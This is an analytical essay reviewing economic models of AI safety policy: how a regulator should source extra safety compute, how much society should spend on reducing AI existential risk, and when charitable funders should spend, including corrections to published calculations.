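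The loss is the same over any period long enough for both the slowed company and the full-speed company to finish. After that they provide identical services, so further years add to the total but leave the difference unchanged. The same 3.61 units are 5 percent of the services of the first two years and 0.37 percent of those of the first five. Under a stricter rule in the companion paper by Gan, which begins with a long spell of safety research, the loss is 13 percent of services over five years but 100 percent over the first two. A law that caps the loss as a percentage would need to name the period, or companies and regulators could disagree about the permitted loss by a factor of 30.

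### Testing for end-of-period artefacts

Energy modellers have long known that the end of the modelled period can distort decisions made before it. *Optimising for the long game* (Ruiz Manuel, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews models that plan national energy investment over several decades. It describes "end effects", which make a model's choices more short-sighted towards the end of the period it covers. A model may count the full cost of building a wind farm five years before the end, but only five years of its output. Gas turbines, which are cheap to build and expensive to run, then look like a better investment than they are.

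Modellers can subtract a salvage value for the wind farm's remaining life, and discounting makes late distortions count for less. Ruiz Manuel and colleagues explain that these corrections reduce end effects but don't eliminate them. Running the model well past the last year of interest is safer.

Economists use similar checks. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) gives the example of DICE-2023, a climate-economy model that runs for 500 years, although often only the first 100 are of interest. A modeller can choose a shorter period if lengthening it has little effect on the results for those years. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, optimises over about 160 years for an 80-year planning period.

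But modelling a longer period wouldn't have revealed the reference reset. Gan already counts service costs for 60 months, and the deadline forces every company to finish by month 30. Extending the count to 100 months would leave the false gain exactly as large, because the error is in what the model assumes about the later months.

A method from energy storage is more useful here. In *How long is long enough?*, Prat, Lusby and colleagues (2024) study an operator who charges and discharges a battery using price forecasts that end on some date. They solve the problem twice, once with the battery as empty as possible on that date and once with it as full as possible. The operator has to commit only to the first part of the schedule, such as the first day. If both solutions can leave the battery equally charged at the end of that day, no later prices can make the first day's schedule wrong. If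 they can't, the forecast is too short, although a small gap between the two charge levels means the error is limited. The proof applies to storage problems, but a modeller can use the same procedure elsewhere by solving a model under the most extreme conditions that seem possible after the modelled period.

For Gan's model, those extremes are full redeployment and no redeployment. At the baseline budget, the best amount of safety research is almost the same in both cases. The best constant rules put 14.8 percent of compute into safety research with full redeployment and 14.3 percent with none, and the best two-stage rules start with 25.8 and 27.2 percent. However, the compute comes from different places, since the share left for research is 50 percent in one case and 40.7 percent in the other. A regulator with this budget could decide now how much compute safety research should get, and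 would need evidence about the use of freed compute only to decide where that compute should come from.

This procedure works only if each continuation treats all policies alike. To check this, a modeller can split the recommended policy's costs into those before and after the date when the reference path ends. Under the reference reset, the 10.25 percent recovered after month 18 is a warning sign, because a policy that sacrifices services shouldn't earn them back just by finishing late. The modeller should then check whether the finished company could get the same gain by copying the slowed one. Here it could, by giving customers 93 percent of its compute. The modeller can also loosen the limits that the best policy runs into. If the policy moves straight to the new limit and appears to improve, as it did when Gan lowered the research floor, the model may be omitting a cost or crediting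 the policy with a gain that is available without it.

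## Reversals caused by parameter values, valuation and new data

In the baseline of Gan's model, customers hold 45 percent of compute after takeoff with no redeployment and 95 percent with full redeployment. The funding threshold, 63.5 percent, lies between these shares, so the advice depends on what happens after takeoff. But the threshold depends on the model's other parameters. If a new parameter value raises it above 95 percent, the regulator should take the next point of safety compute from capability research, whatever happens after takeoff. If a new value lowers it below 45 percent, the regulator should take the point from customers, even if they could never use the compute that research frees.

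Gan varied one parameter at a time, refitting the model to the same risk targets after each change. Several parameters reverse the policy recommendation at plausible values.

### The research share and the cost of delay

The baseline puts half of the company's compute into capability research. Suppose the company instead starts with 65 percent in research, 30 percent serving customers and 5 percent in safety. One percentage point is then a smaller part of the research effort, so losing it delays the end of takeoff by 0.09 months instead of 0.11. Customers start with less compute, so each point they lose is worth more to them because of diminishing returns. Both effects favor taking the point from research. If the research share is 35 percent, both effects favor taking it from customers.

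The table compares taking a point from research with taking one from customers, after the regulator has spent the baseline service budget on compute from customers. The thresholds are Gan's, and the other rows follow from the model's equations.

| Starting research share | 35% | 50% | 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting customer share | 60% | 45% | 30% |
| Delay per point taken from research (months) | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
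| Hazard removed, research ÷ customers | 1.43 | 1.25 | 1.15 |
| Services lost with full redeployment, research ÷ customers | 2.60 | 1.68 | 1.14 |
| Services lost with no redeployment, research ÷ customers | 1.79 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Funding threshold | 46.6% | 63.5% | 97.4% |

Research is the better source when its ratio for hazard is larger than its ratio for services. This happens when the research share is above 64 percent with full redeployment, or above 42 percent without it. At a share of 65 percent, research is slightly better with full redeployment and much better without it. At 35 percent, it is worse in both cases. The redeployment assumption changes which source is better only when the share is between 42 and 64 percent.

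The delay also depends on the exponent that links research speed to research compute, which is 0.5 in the baseline. If the exponent is below 0.31, doubling research compute increases research speed by less than 24 percent, and research should give up compute under either continuation. If it is above 0.85, doubling research compute increases speed by more than 80 percent, and customers should give up compute under either continuation.

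A low exponent means that a company's research depends mostly on things other than compute, such as good ideas or the time that experiments take, so losing some chips delays it little. With an exponent of 0.3, taking a point from research delays the end of takeoff by 0.08 months, and the threshold is 98.2 percent. With an exponent of 1, the delay is 0.15 months and the threshold is 41.1 percent. Company accounts can help establish the research share but not this exponent, because it describes how fast research would have gone with a different amount of compute.

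### Safety learning that needs no compute

In the baseline, half of the safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the extra safety compute that the service budget buys speeds up learning by 36 percent. The speedup would be 18 percent if three quarters of learning needed no dedicated compute, and 7 percent if nine tenths needed none.

When most learning is free, compute taken from customers adds little safety. Slowing research still helps, because it gives all kinds of learning more time before dangerous models arrive. The hazard advantage of taking a point of compute from research grows from 25 percent to about 42 percent when three quarters of learning is free, and to about 93 percent when nine tenths is. The threshold rises from 63.5 percent to 75.2 percent in the first case and 116.0 percent in the second. A threshold above 100 percent means that research is the better source no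 matter how much compute customers can use.

Two other changes have a similar effect, because they also make an extra point of safety compute less useful. Lowering the exponent from 0.5 to 0.2 on the part of learning that needs compute raises the threshold to 95.0 percent, equal to the customer share under full redeployment. A company that starts with 18 percent of its compute in safety has a threshold of 91.1 percent. Its customers could receive at most 82 percent after takeoff, which is below that threshold, so research should give up the next point.

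In the model, the case for slowing down is therefore stronger when extra safety compute is less useful, provided safety researchers still learn a lot over time. If no form of safety research is productive, waiting also has little value, and the threshold falls.

### How much customers value additional compute

Gan's value of services uses the square root of Q, which is customer compute multiplied by model quality. The square root is one case of Q^η, where a lower exponent η means that additional service loses value faster. Changing η produces the largest swings in the threshold.

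| Exponent η | Gain in services from doubling customer compute | Rise in services at the end of takeoff below which research is the better source | Actual rise with full redeployment | Funding threshold | Best constant research share: full redeployment, no redeployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 19% | 72% | 36% | 239.9% | 37.9%, 29.4% |
| 0.5 (baseline) | 41% | 34% | 64% | 63.5% | 50.0%, 40.7% |
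| 0.75 | 68% | 9% | 98% | 42.9% | 50.0%, 50.0% |
| 1 | 100% | −8% | 139% | 36.5% | 50.0%, 50.0% |

With no redeployment, the end of takeoff raises services by 13 percent in every row.

With an exponent of 0.25, customers still receive a lot of freed compute when takeoff ends, but they have little use for it, so waiting sacrifices little value. Better models also add less value, since a tenfold rise in quality multiplies the value of services by 1.8 instead of 3.2. The low exponent also lets an 11.5 percent service budget cover a deeper cut, which would reduce customers' share of compute from 45 to about 28 percent if they bore the whole cut. At that depth, each further percentage point taken from customers causes a relatively large loss of service value.

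With an exponent of 0.75, customers gain so much from additional compute that even a small increase at the end of takeoff is worth getting without delay. The regulator should therefore not intervene in research under either continuation.

Market data offer some evidence about the exponent. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which use grows when the price falls by 1 percent. If the price of a service equals the value of the last unit sold, this elasticity is 1/(1 − η). The baseline exponent implies an elasticity of 2, and an exponent of 0.75 implies 4. Gan cites 2025 work by Demirer and colleagues, who estimated short-run elasticities just above one for tokens, the units of text in which AI companies sell their models' output. An elasticity of 1.11 corresponds to an exponent of 0.1, at which the threshold is 59,989 percent.

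Taken at face value, these estimates make research the better source by an enormous margin, but they describe only the short run. Gan notes that longer-run responses may be larger. A business that sees cheaper tokens this month may need a year to build a product that uses them. The estimates also measure only what customers will pay, and a regulator could reasonably count benefits to other people. Gan therefore treats the exponent as a choice about how to value services rather than an estimate. Two regulators who agree on every technical fact could choose different exponents and reach opposite recommendations.

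### Larger service budgets

The regulator can also reverse the advice by choosing a larger service budget, because the value of the last point of customer compute is proportional to 1/√i, where i is the customer share. Gan shows that the threshold i* follows

√i* = 0.478 √i + 0.244 ρ/√i

where ρ is again the ratio of hazard removed, research to customers. At the baseline budget, i is 0.352 and ρ is 1.25. The two terms are 0.284 and 0.513, and the square of their sum is 0.635. As customers give up more compute, the first term shrinks and the second grows.

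| Service budget (share of takeoff services) | 11.5% | 30.2% | 69.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer share if customers fund all extra safety | 35.2% | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| Services lost per point from customers (index units) | 0.39 | 0.50 | 1.13 |
| Services lost per point from research, full redeployment | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Extra hazard removed by a point from research | 25% | 44% | 69% |
| Funding threshold | 63.5% | 95% | 436% |

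At a budget of 30.2 percent, a point taken from research loses 44 percent more services and removes 44 percent more hazard than a point from the other source, so the two sources are equally good even with full redeployment. Above that budget, research is the better source. Its advantage in reducing hazard grows with the budget because, when the safety share is already large, another point of safety compute adds little knowledge, while an extra month of delay adds a month of learning at a higher rate.

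Just past the switch point, the reversal has little effect on risk. At a budget of 34.5 percent, the best constant rule cuts research from 50 to 48.3 percent and lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.07 percentage points compared with taking the whole budget from customers. Rules with twelve stages lower it by 2.0 points at the same budget and by 8.9 points at a budget of 69.1 percent. They cut research at the start of takeoff, which postpones all the later, more dangerous levels, and then restore it.

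In the baseline, a regulator who asks only for modest sacrifices can therefore leave research alone, but that advice may not hold for one who is prepared to give up a third of customer services.

### Inputs that hardly matter

The most disputed number in the model is the probability of catastrophe at full speed. Gan ran the model with values from 5 to 90 percent, and the funding threshold stayed at 63.5 percent. A higher probability multiplies every hazard by the same factor, so a point from research and a point from customers both remove proportionally more hazard, and the ratio ρ doesn't change. The loss in services doesn't depend on hazard.

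This exact result depends on two conditions. First, Gan kept the proportional effect of a 12-month pause fixed when changing the probability, so a pause that lowers a 75 percent risk to 40 percent lowers a 5 percent risk to 1.9 percent. Second, the model does not weight later services by the probability of survival. Adding that weighting would make the cost side depend on the level of risk and move the threshold.

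Under the best twelve-stage rule that takes compute only from customers, the predicted risk ranges from 2.6 percent to 69.4 percent. Someone who thinks full speed carries a 5 percent risk may see no reason to take compute from anyone, but that estimate does not affect how to spend a given service budget.

The length of takeoff also matters little. The threshold is 60.6 percent for a takeoff of 9 months, 63.5 percent for 18 and 60.9 percent for 36. In a longer takeoff, each percentage point taken from research causes more delay (0.15 months in a 36-month takeoff, compared with 0.07 in a 9-month one), but each point taken from customers also deprives them of services for longer, and the two effects nearly cancel. The tested range covers the AI Futures Project's median forecasts of 9 to 18 months, but not its 90th-percentile forecasts of 3.6 to 15.5 years.

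Assumptions about the shape of the danger have similarly small effects. When Gan cut state risk from half of the total hazard to a quarter, the threshold moved to 65.3 percent. Raising it to three quarters moved the threshold to 61.8 percent. Placing half or nine tenths of the hazard in the second half of the capability range, instead of three quarters, moved the threshold by less than half a percentage point. How much AI helps research matters more. The threshold is 78.6 percent if AI makes research three times as productive by the end of takeoff, instead of ten times, and 53.9 percent if it makes research thirty times as productive. Neither value reverses the advice under either continuation.

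A regulator deciding who should give up compute would therefore learn more from a company's accounts and its customers' behavior than from another forecast of catastrophe.

### Anthropic's accounts

Such accounts appeared while Gan was revising the paper, in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before a planned public share sale. According to its cover, the information is incomplete and may change.

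EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports the company's expense for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. Gan reads the financial statements as showing that at most about $2.4 billion of the 2026 total went to serving paying customers, which leaves at least 73 percent for everything else. The corresponding minimum for 2025 is 62 percent.

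The two figures fall on opposite sides of the 64 percent switch point. If they were research shares, the 2026 figure would make research the better source under either continuation. With the 2025 figure, the better source would depend on the continuation. Because demand for Anthropic's compute has exceeded its capacity, customers would probably give up the compute in that case.

But these figures cover more than research. "Everything else" includes capability research, safety research, free users and the company's internal use of its own models. Suppose the 2026 figure was exactly 73 percent. If safety took 6 percent of research compute, as in the one week for which Anthropic published an estimate, it accounted for up to about four points. Capability research would then fall below 64 percent if free users and internal use took about five more points. Internal use is hard to classify, since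 using a model to write code for its successor is capability research.

The figures are also minimums. The share of spending that didn't go to serving paying customers could have been well above 62 percent in 2025, so the accounts don't establish that the research share crossed the switch point between the two years. They provide no lower bound on the research share and no useful upper bound. Spending also doesn't translate directly into compute, because companies pay different prices for different chips and contracts.

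Estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, are closer to the input the model requires, although they too are in dollars and include some safety work. According to Gan, they put research and development at about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, and at about 60 percent of Anthropic's in 2025. The first estimate is above the upper switch point and the other two are between the switch points. None is below 42 percent, the level under which customers should give up compute regardless of the continuation.

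OpenAI's share apparently fell by about a quarter of its total compute spending in a single year. The model applies the starting split from the moment AI fully automates coding and holds it fixed until the regulator changes it. A regulator would need to know the share at that moment, which could differ a lot from the one in any published accounts.

The uncertainty matters less if freed compute can serve customers. At a research share of 65 percent with full redeployment, the two sources of compute are almost equally good, so a regulator who picks the wrong one loses little. With no redeployment, the best twelve-stage rule that also cuts research lowers the probability of catastrophe by 8.5 percentage points more than taking compute only from customers, compared with 0.9 points in the baseline. A research share near the switch point therefore gives some reason to cut research, even before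 the exact share is known.

### The October and November versions

Gan submitted the first version of the paper on 13 October, about two weeks before the registration statement was filed, so that version couldn't use it. The second version followed on 6 November. The October version concludes that, with a small service budget and the baseline valuation, customers should give up compute if they can use most of the compute freed when takeoff ends. If they can't, research should give up some too.

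In the November conclusion, Gan keeps the condition but also cites the 73 percent figure and advises that extra safety compute should come from slowing capability work, not from customers "who are already rationed". The November abstract gives only the condition, so someone who reads it alone would learn that the answer depends on a threshold, but not that Gan now thinks the evidence from one leading company favors taking the compute from research.

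The equations and baseline calibration give a threshold of 63.5 percent in both versions. The practical advice reversed because a figure from company accounts replaced an assumed research share of 50 percent. The new advice is firmer than the evidence allows, since the body of the November version says the true research share could be below the threshold.

Gan's second argument for the verdict starts from Anthropic's choice to keep compute in research even though customers would buy more of it. That choice suggests that the company values the last unit of research compute above the revenue it could earn. Part of that value comes from staying ahead of rivals, and the choice may not reflect the full risk of catastrophe, so a regulator might reasonably trim research. The argument makes it plausible that the company does too much research from society's point of view, but it doesn't establish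 which source removes more hazard per unit of lost services. Unmet demand can even support the opposite advice, because customers who are short of compute gain more when takeoff ends on time.

The October and November versions set the same service budget, 3.61 index units, but express it as a percentage of different totals. It is 5 percent of the services of the first 24 months in the October version and 11.5 percent of the services of the 18-month takeoff in the November version. The budget at which research becomes the better source under full redeployment is also the same in both, although it is stated as 13.1 percent in October and 30.2 percent in November.

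However, the conversion works only for the baseline valuation. With an exponent of 0.25, later services are worth less relative to earlier ones, so 5 percent of 24 months is a smaller budget than 11.5 percent of takeoff, and the threshold rises from 178.1 percent in October to 239.9 percent in November. With an exponent of 0.75, later services are worth relatively more, and the threshold falls slightly, from 43.9 to 42.9 percent. Both differences come from a real change in the budget, but neither changes which source the model recommends.

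## How much society should spend on reducing AI risk

Gan's regulator works within a fixed budget, but the best budget depends on how much removing risk is worth. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) takes that value from American safety regulation. In his baseline, society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. But his equations count ten years of results and only one year of cost. With all ten years of cost included, the baseline recommendation is to spend nothing, although other plausible assumptions still justify large sums.

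American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones also points to Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP facing a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, though he doesn't claim this was the right amount.

### Consumption against mitigation

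Jones assumes that AI will be developed in any case. Society has an income of 1, spends a share s of it on mitigation, meaning anything that lowers the risk, and consumes the rest. It does this for T years, after which extinction occurs with probability δ. Society chooses s to maximise

u(1 − s) + (1 − δ(s)) · βV

Here u is the utility of consumption, V is the value of the life that follows if there is no extinction, and β discounts it. Future generations count for nothing in the baseline. The risk function, in a form equivalent to Jones's, is

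δ(s) = δ₀ · [1 − φ + φ · (1 − ξ)^(Ts)]

The risk without any spending is δ₀, and φ is the share of it that spending can remove. The effectiveness, ξ, is the fraction of this removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would remove.

At the best level of spending, the utility lost by giving up a little more consumption equals the value of the extra safety:

u′(1 − s) = −δ′(s) · βV

This is the first-order condition. Jones's baseline has a 1 percent risk, half of it removable, over ten years, and a year's GDP eliminates half of the removable part. A life worth $10 million equals about 180 years of average consumption. Jones scales this down to 135, because a 40-year-old with 40 years left will have only 30 left when the danger arrives, and discounting at 1 percent a year leaves about 122. He also assumes that halving someone's consumption makes their last dollar four times as valuable. The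 condition becomes

e^(ks) / (1 − s)² = k · φδ₀ · 122, where k = −T · ln(1 − ξ)

In the baseline, k is 6.93, so the right side is 6.93 × 0.005 × 122, or about 4.23. The left side equals 1 when s is zero and reaches 4.23 when s is 0.158. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP each year for ten years totals 1.58 years of GDP. This eliminates two thirds of the removable risk and leaves a total risk of 0.67 percent.

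Jones also gives a linear approximation:

s ≈ φδ₀ · 122 − 1/(ξT)

The first term is the value of eliminating all the removable risk, about 0.6 of a year's GDP. Subtracting the second term, 0.2, gives 40 percent of GDP. As Jones acknowledges, the approximation is not valid for such large amounts. At 40 percent, society would have spent four years of GDP, and the next dollar would remove only a sixteenth as much risk as the first, rather than the third that the approximation implies. The approximation also holds the value of a dollar of consumption constant, but cutting consumption by 40 percent makes that dollar 2.8 times as valuable. For half the baseline risk, the approximation gives about 10 percent, much closer to the exact 8.3 percent.

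### How the recommendation varies

Jones first changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Recommended spending (% of GDP a year) | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| 20% of risk removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| 80% of risk removable | 20.8 | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
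| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| Value of life $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| Value of life $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

The recommended spending exceeds 5 percent in every case. It falls if spending is less effective, because the safety gained doesn't justify as much sacrifice, and it also falls if spending is more effective, because most of the risk reduction happens sooner.

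These cases cover only a few values, and lowering two of the inputs together can bring the recommendation to zero. Jones therefore runs 10 million simulations, with the risk drawn evenly from 0 to 2 percent, the removable share from 0 to 100 percent, the effectiveness from 0 to 99 percent, the value of life from $5 million to $15 million, and the period from 5 to 20 years. The average recommendation is 8.1 percent of GDP. However, the recommendation is zero in 33.1 percent of the draws and at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent, so it falls between zero and 1 percent in fewer than 2 percent of them. When Jones draws the risk from 0 to 10 percent instead, the average rises to 20.7 percent of GDP and the share of zeros falls to 12.8 percent.

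Jones's January 2025 draft has the same figures as the March version, including the 33.1 percent, but the March wording is more cautious. Jones wrote in January that it "is optimal" to invest at least 1 percent of GDP in most scenarios, but wrote in March, and in the current NBER abstract, that such spending "can be justified".

### When the model recommends no spending

Each further dollar removes less risk than the one before, so if the first dollar isn't worth spending, none is. Setting s to zero in the first-order condition shows when this happens:

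k · φδ₀ · 122 < 1

The baseline value is 4.23, so dividing any one of the factors by more than 4.23 brings the recommended spending to zero. This happens if the removable share alone falls below about 12 percent, the initial risk below 0.24 percent, or the value of life below $2.4 million. It also happens if spending a year's GDP would eliminate less than about 15 percent of the removable risk (−ln(1 − ξ) < 0.164).

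Recommended spending rises steeply above that switch point. If spending a year's GDP on safety research would eliminate 15 percent of the removable risk, society should spend nothing. At 16 percent it should spend 1.7 percent of GDP, and at 20 percent it should spend 7.2 percent. Nobody can estimate the effect of that much research to within five percentage points.

Whether zero spending can be optimal also depends on the form of the risk function. If the exponent changes from Ts (total spending in years of GDP) to √(Ts), spending a year's GDP still eliminates half of the removable risk in the baseline, but the first dollars have a very large effect. Some spending is then always worthwhile, as long as spending can remove any risk.

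### Ten years of spending and one year of cost

*Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), a published comment, compares Jones's advice with actual spending on another extinction risk. By Chevalier's rough estimate, the United States has spent at most $3 billion to cut by 1.2 in 100,000 the probability that an asteroid wipes out its population within ten years. With 340 million people, that comes to about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes as Jones's benchmark. A value that low would bring Jones's published baseline to zero. Chevalier still accepts his central conclusion that society should invest significantly, and she treats the asteroid figure as evidence of what governments do, not necessarily what they should do.

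The same division shows a problem in Jones's baseline. Spending 1.58 years of GDP costs about $135,000 per person and lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which works out to about $40 million per life saved. That is four times the $10 million value of a life that the calculation is supposed to use. The $135,000 is also more than the $100,000 that Jones says a person would pay to avoid the entire 1 percent risk.

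The mismatch comes from the first term of the objective. In the risk function, spending lasts for T years, but u(1 − s) counts only one year of lost consumption, while V measures the rest of life in years of consumption. Multiplying u by T puts the cost and the benefit in the same units. In the baseline, this divides the right side of the first-order condition by ten, from 4.23 to 0.42. Because this is below 1, the recommended spending falls from 15.8 percent of GDP to zero.

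With this correction and the other baseline values, spending is worthwhile only if devoting a year's GDP to it would eliminate more than about 81 percent of the removable risk, or if the initial risk is above 2.4 percent. In roughly 85 percent of Jones's simulated draws, the best choice would be to spend nothing.

If the risk is higher, the corrected model again recommends spending a large share of GDP, 8.3 percent for a 5 percent risk and 15.8 percent for a 10 percent risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question, but he chose 1 percent to be conservative. Someone who expects a 5 or 10 percent risk within ten years could therefore still defend his spending numbers, but someone who accepts his 1 percent baseline could not.

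### Paying forever for certain safety

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, estimate the share of consumption society should be willing to give up every year, forever, to eliminate the risk of human extinction from an AI takeover. In their low-risk case, a takeover brings a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and, if humanity survives that, a 1 percent chance of extinction 50 years later. They find that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption each year in this case. They also study whether AI capable of a takeover should be developed at all.

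They use logarithmic utility, under which giving up a share w of consumption lowers utility by the same amount every year, whatever the level of consumption. For an immediate extinction risk p, the largest acceptable share satisfies

−ln(1 − w) = p · (ln C₀ + g/ρ)

C₀ is current consumption as a multiple of subsistence, g is the growth rate after takeover, and ρ is the discount rate. The paper's tables imply that ln C₀ is about 10.8. With growth and discounting both at 5 percent, a 1 percent immediate risk gives 0.01 × 11.8, which corresponds to a share of about 11 percent. Adding the delayed risk raises the share to 12 percent, the lowest figure in the table for this case. With 30 percent growth and 3 percent discounting, the share is 25 percent.

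Several differences from Jones make these figures hard to compare with his:

- Duration. Payments never end, so each year's share can be smaller. Society would consider 12 percent forever, in the lowest case, as costly as about 28 percent for ten years.
- Certainty. The payment is guaranteed to remove all the risk. The result is therefore a maximum price for perfect safety, and it contains no estimate of what safety research can achieve.
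- Growth. Extinction destroys a future in which consumption grows by 5 to 40 percent a year, while Jones's baseline values life at today's $10 million.
- Risk aversion. Jones fixes the value of life separately, so greater risk aversion mainly makes large sacrifices more painful and lowers spending. Growiec and Prettner derive the value of life from the utility function. Raising their risk-aversion coefficient from 1 to 1.5 increases the value of a year of life from about 11 years of consumption to about 430, and society would then pay almost everything it has.

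The value of life is also high in their logarithmic case. A ln C₀ of 10.8 means that people consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. If they consume the American average of $56,000 a year, subsistence would be little more than a dollar a year. Jones values a life at $10 million, which over 40 remaining years makes each year of life worth 4.5 years of consumption. Using 4.5 instead of 10.8 reduces the lowest figure from 12 to 6 percent.

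Growiec and Prettner link the low-risk case to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts the probability of doom below 0.01 percent. But the two 1 percent risks in that case apply only if a takeover happens, and in their illustration of his view, the chance that transformative AI arrives and takes over is half a percent. In the lowest case, someone who had to pay before knowing whether that would happen would give up about 0.06 percent of consumption a year. The claim of at least 10 percent therefore holds for a risk of about 2 percent, but not for the lowest estimates that experts have given.

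### More than now, or a particular amount

The effectiveness of safety spending is the weakest input to all of these recommendations, and Jones had no data on it when he chose his baseline. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, asks what the investment would consist of and points out that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect the pace of AI development. If mitigation means slowing AI, much of what society gives up is the benefits of AI rather than money in a safety budget. Chevalier adds that engineers understand how to deflect an asteroid much better than anyone understands how to make advanced AI safe.

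Jones replies that the exact number matters less than the direction. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he said he couldn't give the exact amount, but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". Shulman and Thornley similarly conclude that standard cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending on reducing catastrophic risks in general, without appealing to the far future.

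Showing that society should spend more than it does now takes much less information than showing exactly how much it should spend, because the first depends only on what the next dollar would achieve. If each life is valued at $10 million, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so another $1 billion is worth spending if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than about 1 in 3.4 million. This calculation leaves out everyone in other countries and all future generations.

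Whether the first billion dollars clears even this low bar depends on the risk function. It lowers the probability by about 1 in 8 million under Jones's baseline function, which is too little, and by about 1 in 49,000 under the square-root version, which is more than enough. Both versions assume that spending a year's GDP eliminates half of the removable risk, so measuring that number perfectly would not settle whether to spend the first billion.

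The square-root version is more plausible for small budgets, because a field that starts with little money can fund its most promising work first. Actual budgets are still small compared with GDP. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate of about $50 million for work on catastrophic AI risks in 2020. Spending has grown since, but even if Anthropic had devoted 6 percent of all its compute spending to safety in the first half of 2026, it would have spent only about $540 million. One percent of American GDP is more than $300 billion a year.

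With the square-root risk function, the corrected cost and Jones's other baseline values, optimal spending is about 0.34 percent of GDP, or roughly $100 billion a year. Jones ends the August 2025 slides by describing a similar amount, a third of 1 percent of GDP, as "straightforward to justify". The match is a coincidence, because the slides use the original risk function, under which the corrected baseline gives zero. Doubling the initial risk to 2 percent would roughly triple the square-root recommendation, so anyone proposing $100 billion would need evidence about both the risk and how much the spending would reduce it.

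## When a charitable funder should spend its money

Jones's model spreads spending evenly over ten years. A charity with a fixed fortune also has to decide when to spend it. Money it keeps earns a return and can pay for more work later, but advanced AI may arrive first, and the chance to influence it may then be gone.

In the simplest version of this problem, a unit of safety research always costs the same. It helps only if the funder buys it before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. A dollar spent today buys one unit. A dollar invested for a year at a return of r buys 1 + r units, provided AGI hasn't arrived in the meantime. If the chance of arrival within the year is p, waiting is better when

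(1 + r)(1 − p) > 1

At a return of 8.5 percent, a funder should spend now if it thinks AGI has more than a 7.8 percent chance of arriving this year, and wait if it thinks the chance is lower.

Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a much richer model in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022). They advised funders to spend at least 5 percent of their capital a year on reducing AI risk, and in some cases up to 35 percent. They estimated that funders were spending at most 3 percent at the time.

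### Money, research and influence

The model has a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI safety and divides its spending between research and influence. Research includes technical knowledge, trained researchers and safe AI models. Influence is the degree of control over how companies develop AGI, for instance through personal contacts or legislation. With the baseline numbers, the stocks of money (M), research (R) and influence (I) change each year as follows:

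dM/dt = r·M − x_R − x_I

dR/dt = x_R^0.3 − 0.03·R

dI/dt = c·x_I^0.2·I^0.3 − 0.25·I

The funder chooses x_R and x_I, its yearly spending on research and influence. Its capital starts at $4 billion, and the growth rate r falls from 20 percent a year towards 8.5 percent. Spending has steeply diminishing returns within each year because the exponents are 0.3 for research and 0.2 for influence. Doubling research spending produces 23 percent more research, and doubling influence spending produces 15 percent more influence.

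Both stocks also decay, with influence losing half its value in about 2.8 years and research in about 23. Existing influence makes further influence easier to get (the factor I^0.3), but competition for developers' attention makes it more expensive. The factor for this competition, c, was 1 in 2015 and 0.6 in 2022, and eventually falls to 0.02.

Research and influence together determine preparedness, S, and each can partly replace the other. If AGI arrives, the probability that it goes well is

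Q = 1/(1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

This is an S-shaped curve, so the probability rises slowly with preparedness at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The constants l and S₀ represent how hard it is to make AGI safe. The funder maximises Q averaged over the possible arrival dates, with a discount of 2 percent a year for other events that could make the work useless. Money left over when AGI arrives has no value.

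The model can include a "fire alarm", a late warning that AGI is a known time away. The funder can then spend a chosen fraction of its remaining money on last-minute work. The main results do not include the fire alarm.

Cook supplied the estimates for the model's roughly 40 inputs and wrote that he had spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more".

### Advice by arrival date and difficulty

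In each cell of the table, the first figure is the recommended annual spending from 2022 to 2030, as a percentage of capital. The second is how much better the best schedule does on the funder's objective than spending a constant 4 percent a year.

| Chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | 25%; 37.6% better | 18%; 18.4% better | 15%; 11.8% better |
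| 10% (medium) | 30%; 39.3% better | 12%; 14.9% better | 10%; 12.0% better |
| 4% (hard) | 35%; 12.3% better | 6–8%; 5.9% better | 5–9%; 1.6% better |

The spending rates are approximate, and the ranges appear where Cook and Corlouer give more than one figure for the same case.

Earlier AGI arrival favors faster spending at every level of difficulty. A harder problem favors more spending if AGI is likely by 2030, but less if the median arrival date is 2040 or 2050. The S-shaped curve probably explains this, because a funder far below the steep part of the curve gains little from early work and, given enough time, can save until it can afford to reach that part.

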